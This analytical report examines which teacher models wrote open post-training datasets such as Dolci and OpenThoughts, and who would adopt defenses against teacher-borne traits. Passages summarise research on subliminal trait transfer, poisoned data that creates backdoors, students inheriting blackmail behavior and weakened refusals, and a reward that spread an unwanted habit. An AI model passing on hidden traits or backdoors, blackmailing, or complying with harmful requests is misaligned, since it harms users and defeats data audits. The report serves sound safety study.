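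The model that writes the better answers in preference data may not need to be large. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairing Qwen3 4B with Qwen3 0.6B raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student's average over four benchmarks by 0.46 points, while pairing Qwen3 32B with the same weak model raised it by 0.67. Both gains are small, but they suggest that a builder could use a smaller trusted model and lose very little.

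The Instruct models don't need visible reasoning, so Ai2 could use more teachers for them. Its first attempt to modernize the pool did not improve on the old data, probably because nearly all the new models were good and their answers differed too little in quality. The team then always included weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Using more teachers improved the student in this case. An early Instruct model averaged 57.4 with these pairs, 57.6 with the Qwen pairs and 60.4 with both.

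A builder can sometimes get around hidden reasoning by asking a closed model to write out its steps as ordinary text. Ai2 did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini for exercises such as finding the error in a program or working back from an answer to the original problem. It used the resulting text in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining. In a small trial, this data raised the score on a math benchmark by about 14 points over a strong mix of math and code. The Olmo Hybrid team later had GPT-4.1 write most of the reasoning for its new tool-use examples.

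Some base models have already been trained on a teacher's text. A fine-tuner who starts from Olmo 3's base model to avoid its post-training teachers still gets a model trained on some text that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote.

### Price, licences and terms of service

Builders spend the least when they reuse answers that someone else has already paid to generate. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Dolci Think SFT builds on the open datasets OpenThoughts3, Nemotron and SYNTHETIC-2. Ai2 kept the OpenThoughts3 answers that were complete and regenerated only those that had been cut off, using QwQ-32B, the same model that wrote the originals.

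QwQ wrote about 1.77 million of the answers in the 7B version of Dolci Think SFT. If those answers average 10,000 tokens, replacing them all with another teacher's would have taken about 16,000 GPU-hours at Llama 3.3 70B's generation speed, or about $47,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. A large lab could afford that, but reusing the existing answers is free, although it also keeps the original teacher's traits.

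Price affected FinePhrase more directly. Niklaus and colleagues chose SmolLM2 because it was small and models trained on its output scored well. SmolLM2 and most of the team come from Hugging Face, but their comparison with other model families gives a good reason for the choice apart from loyalty.

Licences push builders toward open models, especially those from Qwen and DeepSeek. Qwen released QwQ-32B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which is also permissive, and expressly allowed others to train models on its outputs. Bespoke Labs, one of the groups behind OpenThoughts, thanks both developers for their permissive licences in *openthinker is a decensored reasoning model*. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has also allowed training on Llama's outputs, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must give it a name that begins with "Llama".

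OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict the use of their services' outputs to develop competing models. These restrictions discourage companies from using closed models as teachers, even when they trust those models more than the open alternatives. Some open datasets still contain answers from OpenAI's models. Ai2 used GPT-4.1 to replace answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its Instruct data, and used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to write 200,000 examples of simulated tool use.

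Whether a nonprofit's open model counts as a competitor is a legal question, and the answer may differ for a company that later downloads the data. A permissive licence on the dataset doesn't settle the question. Ai2 removed examples with non-commercial or unclear licences from its SFT data. This saves fine-tuners some checking but doesn't change the terms of the services that generated the remaining examples.

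### How much comes from Qwen?

QwQ-32B wrote the great majority of Dolci Think SFT. *Olmo 3* lists the number of examples from each source and describes how Ai2 obtained the answers. The totals below add up those numbers for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the answers | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 1,766,758 | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 283,074 | 12% |
| SYNTHETIC-2, Nemotron code and Olmo identity prompts | 218,636 | 10% |

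The last row combines sources that the description doesn't clearly match to individual teachers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) names only QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 as teachers of the Think SFT model, so those two may have written nearly all of the answers in this row too. The shares count examples, although a long answer gives its teacher more influence than a short one.

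Many of the questions also appear more than once. OpenThoughts3 has 16 answers to each of its math questions, and Ai2 kept that repetition. Collecting several answers to each question from the same teacher is an easy way to enlarge a dataset when good questions are scarce, but it means the student trains repeatedly on that teacher's habits.

The Think DPO dataset relies on Qwen even more, since Qwen models wrote both answers in all 200,000 pairs. Removing Qwen's influence from Olmo 3 Think would therefore require replacing most of the SFT data and all of the DPO data.

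QwQ also influences Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without visible reasoning. Ai2 trained it starting from the Think model's weights after SFT, because this raised an intermediate version's average from 44.5 to 47.8. The Instruct model can therefore keep traits that the Think model picked up from QwQ, even though much of its later training data came from OpenAI's models. Removing QwQ's answers only from the Instruct data would not prevent this. Skipping the Think stage would, but it would lower the average by about 3.3 points.

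Qwen is just as prominent among students. Raoof and colleagues compared six open-data agents with 32 billion parameters, and all of them started from Qwen3-32B. The comparison covered only models built on Qwen3 or an earlier base, so it overstates Qwen's share of the field, but it shows how many teams had settled on the same student. Raoof and colleagues kept Qwen3 after other researchers had moved to Qwen3.5, so that their results would remain comparable throughout the project. They did not test students from other families.

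Keeping the same student is sensible because it makes results comparable, but it also makes cross-family students rarer. If everyone reports results on Qwen, a builder who switches to Gemma or Llama has to train the new student on the rival datasets too before claiming an improvement. New Qwen models are also released often, so fine-tuners can move to a newer model without leaving the family. Hugging Face's *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced the latest generation on December 4.

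### Protection by accident

Some builders have adopted one of the three defenses without intending to.

**Cross-family students.** OpenThoughts-Agent's GLM teacher and Qwen students have different base models, which nearly rules out trait transfer through shared weights. FinePhrase also rules it out, because Niklaus and colleagues trained its Qwen2-architecture test students from random weights that the SmolLM2 teacher does not share.

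Ai2 gets the same protection by training its own base models, so subliminal signals from QwQ, R1 or GPT-4.1 should have little effect on Olmo 3. Slanted content in those teachers' outputs can still affect it.

This protection can disappear when someone uses the data to train a different student. Alibaba built QwQ-32B on Qwen2.5-32B, so when someone fine-tunes Qwen2.5-32B on Dolci Think SFT, about 78% of the examples come from a teacher built on the same model. Traits can then pass through the shared weights, even though the data is the same as what Ai2 published. OpenThoughts3 avoids this problem because its student is a smaller Qwen model.

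Builders can't easily prevent such pairings, since they don't know who will use the data. Ai2 reports that Domyn used Dolci's preference pairs to train its Domyn Small model, which gained 10.1 points on a graduate-level science benchmark. Ai2 could write about Domyn, which is similar to a customer, but most people who download a dataset never report what they trained.

Dolci Think SFT divides its prompts between two main teachers by subject. QwQ wrote the answers on math, science and precise instructions and most of those on code. R1 wrote the answers for ordinary chat, safety prompts and many languages. Like PerSyn's router, this division lets each teacher's habits through undiluted in its own subjects, which random assignment would have avoided.

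Preference pairs from one model family may give a different kind of protection. If Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B both avoid a subject in the same way, training a student to prefer one model's answers over the other's does little to teach it to avoid that subject. The pairs would still pass on any slant that is stronger in the larger model, and nobody has measured how much of a shared slant cancels out.

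QwQ-32B, GLM 4.7 and SmolLM2 all replaced or beat stronger models as teachers. Ai2 also used an older model of its own, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, to write exercises about long documents for Olmo 3, after trying several open and closed models. This comes close to the trusted-teacher defense, because Ai2 knows how it trained OLMo 2. But none of these choices followed an audit for teacher-borne traits, so a builder who copies them has little evidence that the weaker teacher has fewer of those traits.

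### What the builders check

Ai2 comes closest to filtering for teacher-borne traits. Its SFT filters remove answers that mention other developers or a date cutoff, and reasoning that contains too many Chinese characters or reflects Chinese political values. The date filter may partly explain why Olmo's original answers did not make Google DeepMind's student doubt that the year was 2026. The political filter probably catches obvious statements but misses some text that passes on a slant, since Conmy's Llama student picked up censorship from Qwen answers that a classifier had screened.

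Bespoke Labs tested for censorship after training by comparing answers from OpenThinker-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. OpenThinker gave the most straightforward answers, although its developers had built it on Qwen and trained it on R1's answers. The evidence is encouraging but informal, and it concerns an earlier dataset than OpenThoughts3. The test does show that builders can check for a trait when they think users will care about it. People had already downloaded OpenThinker about half a million times from Ollama, a service for running models at home.

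The other projects paid less attention to the question. Raoof and colleagues discuss the misuse of capable agents and recommend human oversight and sandboxing (isolating an agent from systems it could damage), but they do not discuss what a Qwen student might pick up from its GLM teacher. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) lists training a model's character, and its effects on safety and trust, among vastly underexplored research questions.

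Publishing the data lets other people find what the builders missed. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the interpretability company Goodfire investigated why Olmo complied with more harmful requests after preference training. Goodfire traced part of the problem to Dolci pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. A builder could create such pairs by accident if the stronger model tends to help and the weaker one tends to refuse, even if neither has an unusual trait.

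Goodfire's method predicts which behaviors a preference dataset will strengthen before the full training run. It also found a change that nobody would have thought to test for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, so it might also find a more serious trait that the builder hadn't named. The method works on preference pairs, so it doesn't directly solve the problem for ordinary SFT answers.

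### What hubs check and what they leave to uploaders

Hugging Face mainly checks whether files are safe to open. Its documentation describes automatic scans for malware, leaked passwords and access keys, and suspicious code in pickle files, which can run programs when someone loads them. These scans don't test what a student model would learn from the text.

Hugging Face encourages uploaders to describe a dataset in a dataset card, which can include its licence, languages, size and sources, but they can publish without one. The dataset *Inoculation Training*, for example, combines examples from Dolci with forum-style documents about AI alignment, and its page shows the notice "No dataset card yet". Some examples have identifiers containing "r1", which suggests that DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers, but fine-tuners shouldn't have to guess the teacher from identifiers.

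Links between models and datasets only partly help readers identify a model's teachers. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a repackaged version of an NVIDIA model, has a tag for the dataset nemotron-post-training-v3. A reader can follow the tag to the dataset, but then depends on NVIDIA to disclose the source of each answer. If the dataset incorporates older ones, the reader has to check their cards too, and a single missing card can end the search.

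*Solace 1.0 Omni* labels its examples by model, so a fine-tuner can select or remove DeepSeek-V4's answers with one line of code. Its builder searched Hugging Face for the names of frontier models, found more than 70 candidate datasets, and reports inspecting each one by hand. The labels are only as reliable as the source datasets, and searching for famous model names selects teachers by reputation instead of clean behavior.

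Regulation may push model developers to keep better records. Ai2 notes that the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. But a summary that lists datasets would still leave out many of the teachers unless the datasets' builders had recorded which teachers they used.

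## Who would adopt each defense, and why do so few?

Fine-tuners are the most likely to adopt a defense on purpose, because they choose the student and have to live with its behavior. Large dataset projects can afford to replace a teacher, but most of the benefit would go to people they never meet. Nobody has counted how many builders use the defenses, though the datasets described earlier suggest that few do so on purpose. The best-supported explanation is that nobody measures whether a dataset is free of unwanted traits, so builders get no credit for making one that is.

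### Builders pay and strangers benefit

The builder of a public dataset doesn't choose which student models are trained on it. For example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) made a dataset called Infinity Instruct for its own models, then released it. Within three months, outside developers had used it to post-train more than 130 models, according to a BAAI developer interviewed for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people from 14 open-model projects. BAAI could not have ensured that all those models came from a different family than its teacher.

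So the fine-tuner has to apply the cross-family defense, and a builder can only make that easier. The simplest way is to name the teacher and its base model. A builder can also publish two versions of the answers, written by teachers from different families, so that each fine-tuner can pick the version whose teacher is unrelated to their student. If the two teachers have different base models, at least one of them will have a different base model from the student's.

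A second version of the example dataset of 100,000 answers would take $9 to $270 of computing and a few days of work. It would do nothing about slanted content. A careless fine-tuner who trained on both versions would also expose the student to both teachers' traits.

Regeneration protects everyone who downloads the dataset, but the builder pays for all of it. Suppose it costs C, the builder's own models gain B from it, and each of n outside fine-tuners gains b. It is worth doing overall if

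B + nb > C

but the builder comes out ahead only if B > C. At the earlier prices, a week of an engineer's time and $270 of computing come to $4,270. Spread over 130 models, that is about $33 each, which many fine-tuners would probably pay for a cleaner dataset. But they have no easy way to pay it, and the builder has no easy way to collect.

### Hubs

A hub controls what uploaders must declare, what its search pages show and which datasets it promotes. It can replace a teacher or mix several only in datasets that its own staff build, because it doesn't write the answers in the others.

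The hub could help most with the cross-family defense. If uploaders had to name the teacher model, the hub could warn anyone about to fine-tune a model with the same base. The software would be simple, but the hub would have to persuade uploaders to fill in the field, and developers dislike paperwork. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), not the team that studied subliminal learning in Pythia models, interviewed 17 developers of generative models for *Navigating Uncertainties*. One active contributor to Hugging Face complained about having to read very long model cards. Another said that users skip the documentation and ask for recommendations on Discord. Requiring one field seems more realistic than requiring a long questionnaire.

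Testing every dataset would cost too much. Hugging Face hosts around 500,000 datasets, according to Linåker and colleagues, and training one test student on each at $480 would cost $240 million. Testing the 100 most popular would cost only $48,000, and would probably cover a large share of downloads if dataset downloads are as concentrated as model downloads, where 1% of models account for 99% of downloads.

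Hubs also have many datasets written by the same teacher, which few fine-tuners have. STIFLE, the method from *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* for finding unnamed traits, needs such datasets. A hub could train students on samples from ten datasets that QwQ-32B wrote, which would take about 160 GPU-hours. Someone would still have to interpret the result, since it might be nothing worse than QwQ's usual tone.

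The hub would gain some protection from scandal and perhaps a reputation for safer data. But showing a badge for datasets that passed could mislead users. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a survey of 62 practitioners in which visible security settings affected how safe people felt loading a shared model. Users might likewise take a badge for one trait, or even an existing malware scan, as a sign that the whole dataset is clean.

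### Large dataset projects

Projects such as OpenThoughts and Dolci control the prompts, the teacher and the filters, and they already have the equipment to train test students. They have the resources to use any of the defenses. Those that train their own models on the data also get part of the benefit, so they are the most likely to regenerate answers.

Dataset builders would probably replace some answers to remove a trait they had already found, especially if replacing a few percent of the answers was enough. They would be less likely to replace a whole dataset as a precaution, because they would risk lower scores to prevent a problem nobody has shown they have.

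Time is a bigger obstacle than money. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 practitioners and 10 experts in responsible AI at 14 American organizations. Practitioners usually generated data with whatever model their organization had available or one they considered state of the art. They mostly checked the output by "eyeballing" it. One said that colleagues didn't want to validate data because everything was urgent, and another described several failed attempts to document synthetic data better while working so fast.

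Most of those practitioners worked in companies, and the big open projects choose their teachers more carefully, at least where benchmark scores are concerned.

Large projects are also the only builders likely to try consensus distillation, since it takes several weeks of engineering. The evidence may not persuade them yet, because in some of the main tests, Narang and colleagues used one Qwen3-8B model to generate every source from the same pool of prompts, and kept only 1,000 answers per source.

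### Small builders

A small builder has the same control over the teacher but a much smaller budget, sometimes their own money. A few hundred dollars and a week of evenings is a lot to ask of a volunteer, and *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), which came out of a meeting of 30 open-data specialists convened by Mozilla and EleutherAI, notes that the field often relies on volunteers.

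In return, the builder might get some recognition from peers, a motive that developers mentioned to Linåker and colleagues. But careful work on risks often goes unnoticed. One developer whom Tang and colleagues interviewed had written at length about a model's biases and limitations and never received feedback on that section. Another, whose team had removed opted-out material and tried to provoke the model into bad behavior, said people called such sections good but unnecessary.

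Small builders are most likely to adopt a defense when it also saves them money or effort. A small open model is cheaper to run than a large one, so someone starting a new dataset may choose a weaker teacher anyway. Someone who combines existing datasets gets several teachers without extra work, although many of those datasets may trace back to Qwen. Labelling each answer with the model that wrote it takes little work during generation but can be impossible afterwards.

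### Fine-tuners and Alex Cloud's advice

Fine-tuners control the student and benefit directly if it turns out well. Alex Cloud, who led the owl study, gave them practical advice in an interview with VentureBeat. Asked about using several different teachers, Cloud said it "might be prohibitively expensive" and suggested that using different base models for the teacher and student might be enough. The two models can come from the same family.

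Cloud said that developers who generate training data with a version of their student's base model should ask whether that version has other properties they don't want, and use a different model if it does. Developers who don't train this way may not need to change anything. Cloud also told Brodsky, for IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, that developers need to worry in only "a limited number of settings".

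Someone fine-tuning on Dolci Think SFT can easily apply the advice by choosing a smaller Qwen model or a Gemma model as the student instead of Qwen2.5-32B, the main teacher's base model.

Cloud was asked about subliminal learning, and the advice is good for that, but it doesn't cover slanted content, such as the censorship that Conmy's Llama student learned from a Qwen teacher. A fine-tuner who follows it should still test the student for such traits.

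Calling the use of several teachers "prohibitively expensive" also seems too pessimistic in some cases. It may be true if every teacher answers every prompt, but assigning each prompt to one randomly chosen teacher takes no more answers than using a single teacher.

A fine-tuner starting a new project can choose an unrelated student with almost no extra work. One who has already built prompts, tests and software around Qwen may need a week or more to switch, and might prefer to keep the student and try liminal training. A fine-tuner can also regenerate the answers for private use, but then pays the whole cost alone.

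### Who would do what

In the table below, J marks a judgment about how likely an actor is to adopt a defense. The other entries follow from what each actor controls and from the earlier cost estimates for 100,000 answers.

| Actor | Weaker trusted teacher | Several teachers | Cross-family student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Can't rewrite uploaders' answers, but can promote tested datasets. Unlikely to do so soon (J) | Can show which teachers contributed. Plausible if uploaders declare them (J) | Can warn when teacher and student share a base model. Plausible (J) |
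| Large dataset project | Controls the teacher. Pays $490–750 with a test student, plus days of work. Plausible for a known trait, unlikely as a precaution (J) | A random mix costs about the same in computing. Plausible if scores hold up (J). Consensus distillation takes weeks and is unlikely (J) | Chooses the student only for its own models. Can name the teacher, which is likely (J), or publish two versions, which is unlikely (J) |
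| Small builder | Controls the teacher. Pays $9–270 without a test student. Plausible when the weaker model is also cheaper (J) | Can combine existing datasets for free. Likely, but seldom for protection (J) | Can name the teacher for almost nothing. Plausible (J) |
| Fine-tuner | Can regenerate a private copy at the same price. Unlikely (J) | Can combine datasets by different teachers. Plausible (J) | Controls the student. Pays nothing extra for a new project, or about a week's work to switch. The likeliest deliberate defense (J) |

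### Do the usual explanations hold up?

A builder could give several reasons for doing nothing. Some are good reasons, but there is little sign that builders actually weighed them.

**The experiments use small or artificial traits.** This objection largely holds for subliminal learning. Gisler and colleagues, for example, say that their strict filtering does not represent real data pipelines. Dubiński and colleagues transferred more complex behavior, including a backdoor (a behavior that appears only after a trigger), but they warn that the effect depends heavily on the exact setup. The objection is much weaker for slanted content, since Conmy and Google DeepMind transferred blackmail behavior through ordinary answers from released models.

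No one seems to have publicly traced harm from a released model to a teacher's hidden trait in an open dataset. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the nearest real incident, in which OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins as metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures began with a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward happened to favor answers that mentioned them. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The company thinks that training on a model's own outputs strengthens habits like this.

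This habit shows that an unwanted trait can get into a major developer's training data through model-written answers. It isn't an example of a hidden trait in an open dataset, because it was a harmless, visible habit inside one company, and a reward started it.

**Dataset rankings count only benchmark scores.** The evidence for this is good. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, ranks more than 120 post-training datasets by fine-tuning the same base models on each and testing the resulting models on 22 benchmarks of general knowledge, math, code and reasoning. Its stated principle is that a dataset's value is "demonstrated solely by its ability to concretely improve a model's capabilities". The team reviews each dataset's content for safety before including it, but a model that picked up censorship or a tendency to blackmail would lose no points.

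Developers describe the same priorities. One whose startup makes efficient models told Tang and colleagues that measuring bias or hallucinations was technically possible, but the company was focusing on efficiency first. Another asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses.

**There is no accepted way to measure teacher-borne traits in a dataset.** This explanation is also well supported, and it partly explains why rankings ignore the problem. One developer in the same interviews tested a model for bias with the FairFace benchmark because it was easy to run and other people used it. The same developer didn't report hallucinations because they had rarely seen companies use benchmarks for them. If there were an easy, widely used test for teacher-borne traits, at least some builders would probably run it.

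Such a test is hard to design because a dataset free of one trait can still carry another. The result can also depend on what else the student learns from. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once clean data is added, so a good result for one dataset may not hold for a mixture. A realistic measure would report how often a particular student showed each of several named traits, but it would not guarantee that the dataset is safe.

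Few builders may adopt defenses because they haven't heard of the problem, but the evidence is mixed. Many probably have heard of it, since the owl study appeared in *Nature* and general outlets such as Live Science covered it. Kapania and colleagues held their interviews in 2024, before the study came out, so the interviews can't show whether builders know about it now, and no later survey seems to have asked.

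Their interviews show that practitioners already knew that a model's limits carry over into the data it writes. Some needed offensive text for safety tests, which ordinary models refused to write, so they used models they believed had no safety training. Practitioners evidently pick a different teacher when a trait gets in the way of their work. A hidden trait doesn't get in the way, and that seems a better explanation than ignorance for why so few adopt defenses.

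The interviews also suggest that people assume somebody else is checking, a reason missing from the usual list. One developer saw no need to report a model's biases because the dataset was public, and guessed that other people "might" be evaluating it. Another told users to check the model again for their own purposes. Nobody tests a popular dataset if its builders leave the testing to fine-tuners and the fine-tuners assume it has already been done.

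These are small studies of people in America and Europe, and the developers talked mostly about models rather than datasets. The studies show that these attitudes exist but not how common they are.

### Are builders right to wait?

Builders who want to wait can point out how fragile subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, and in Qwen the trait mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt after training.

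A builder who switches teachers now may also make things worse, because the new teacher could have a worse trait that nobody has tested for. Better tools may be on the way. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the weight changes implied by a biased teacher's data correlate with the internal vector that produced the bias. This correlation might eventually let a builder check a dataset without training a student on it. A dataset is easy to replace later, so waiting seems to have little downside.

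The weakness of this argument is that other people train models in the meantime. If BAAI had found a problem in Infinity Instruct after three months, it could have fixed the dataset in a week, but not the 130 models trained on it.

The fragility of trait transfer is also limited reassurance, because a fine-tuner could unknowingly choose a combination of model and prompt that makes the transfer strong. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested a Qwen student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the student named wolves in up to 98% of its answers, compared with 50% under Qwen's default prompt and 9% before training.

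The traits can also be more serious than a love of wolves. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of two chat models so that they refused fewer harmful requests. Each altered model then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of the original model on the answers. They measured how much of the damage got through:

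transfer ratio = (student's harmful rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate)

The most heavily altered Qwen2.5-7B teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 4 before the change. A student trained on its answers gave 60, and a control student trained on the normal teacher's answers gave 6. The student's increase over the control was therefore 0.61 times the teacher's increase, or (60 − 6) / (92 − 4). A builder who read the training data would have seen harmless questions with ordinary answers.

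The Llama-2-7B student was more resistant, giving only 5 unsafe answers when its teacher gave 45, and 25 when its teacher gave 94. The students shared their teachers' base models and trained with a form of LoRA, so a fine-tuner who followed Cloud's advice would have avoided this setup. The answers might also have been more compliant in tone, which would make this partly a case of slanted content.

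The main argument against waiting is that the lack of known incidents proves little, because nobody would notice one. Hadley and Gultepe say that standard audits of training data would miss a subliminal signal. Data attribution, which tries to trace a behavior to the examples that caused it, doesn't reliably filter out such signals either, according to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026).

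The lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety when people are less likely to notice an incident and trace it to the dataset. If the chance of that happening is d for each incident, the chance of hearing about none of n incidents is (1 − d)ⁿ. With 50 incidents, the chance of hearing nothing is about 60% if d is 1%, but only 0.5% if d is 10%. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread, obvious harm, but poor evidence against subtle harm.

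The goblin case suggests that tracing is hard even in good conditions. OpenAI's users could see the word, and the company had all its training data and usage records. It first clearly noticed the pattern in November and retired the Nerdy personality the following March. By the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. A fine-tuner who sees only the finished dataset would find tracing much harder, particularly if the trait is an omission, such as missing facts about Tiananmen.

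This reply doesn't show that hidden traits are common. It is a good argument for testing students and naming teachers, which take little effort, but a weaker one for rewriting every dataset. Builders can reasonably wait for better evidence before replacing a teacher with no known problems. Waiting to name the teacher is harder to defend, because fine-tuners can't choose an unrelated student without knowing which teacher was used.

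### What would change their minds

Published figures for both the capability penalty and the reduction in a trait would make it easier to persuade a large project. The six-student comparison described earlier would be convincing and would cost about $2,900 in computing. If the penalty were under a point, a project could replace its teacher without worrying about its ranking.

Adding a trait score to the rankings could cost less. *OpenDataArena* has already done more than 600 training runs, with students from both the Llama and Qwen families. If the team kept the models, giving 600 of them a 300-question test for one trait would take at most 150 GPU-hours, or $450. Builders could then compete on that score as they do on math, though some would train specifically to pass the test. Results for both families would also give fine-tuners a rough idea of whether a trait depends on the student.

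A default setting in generation software would probably do more than advice to get small builders to adopt these defenses. The software could write the teacher's exact name and base model into every example unless the builder turned this off, and it could offer a choice between one teacher and a random mix. Training software could use the same labels to warn anyone fine-tuning a student that shares the teacher's base model.

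A hub is more likely to require those labels if its users need them to satisfy a customer or regulator. A bank buying a fine-tuned model could ask which models generated the training data, and the seller would then prefer datasets that list them. According to Kapania and colleagues, a November 2024 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly recommended that developers document the names of any models used to generate synthetic training data.
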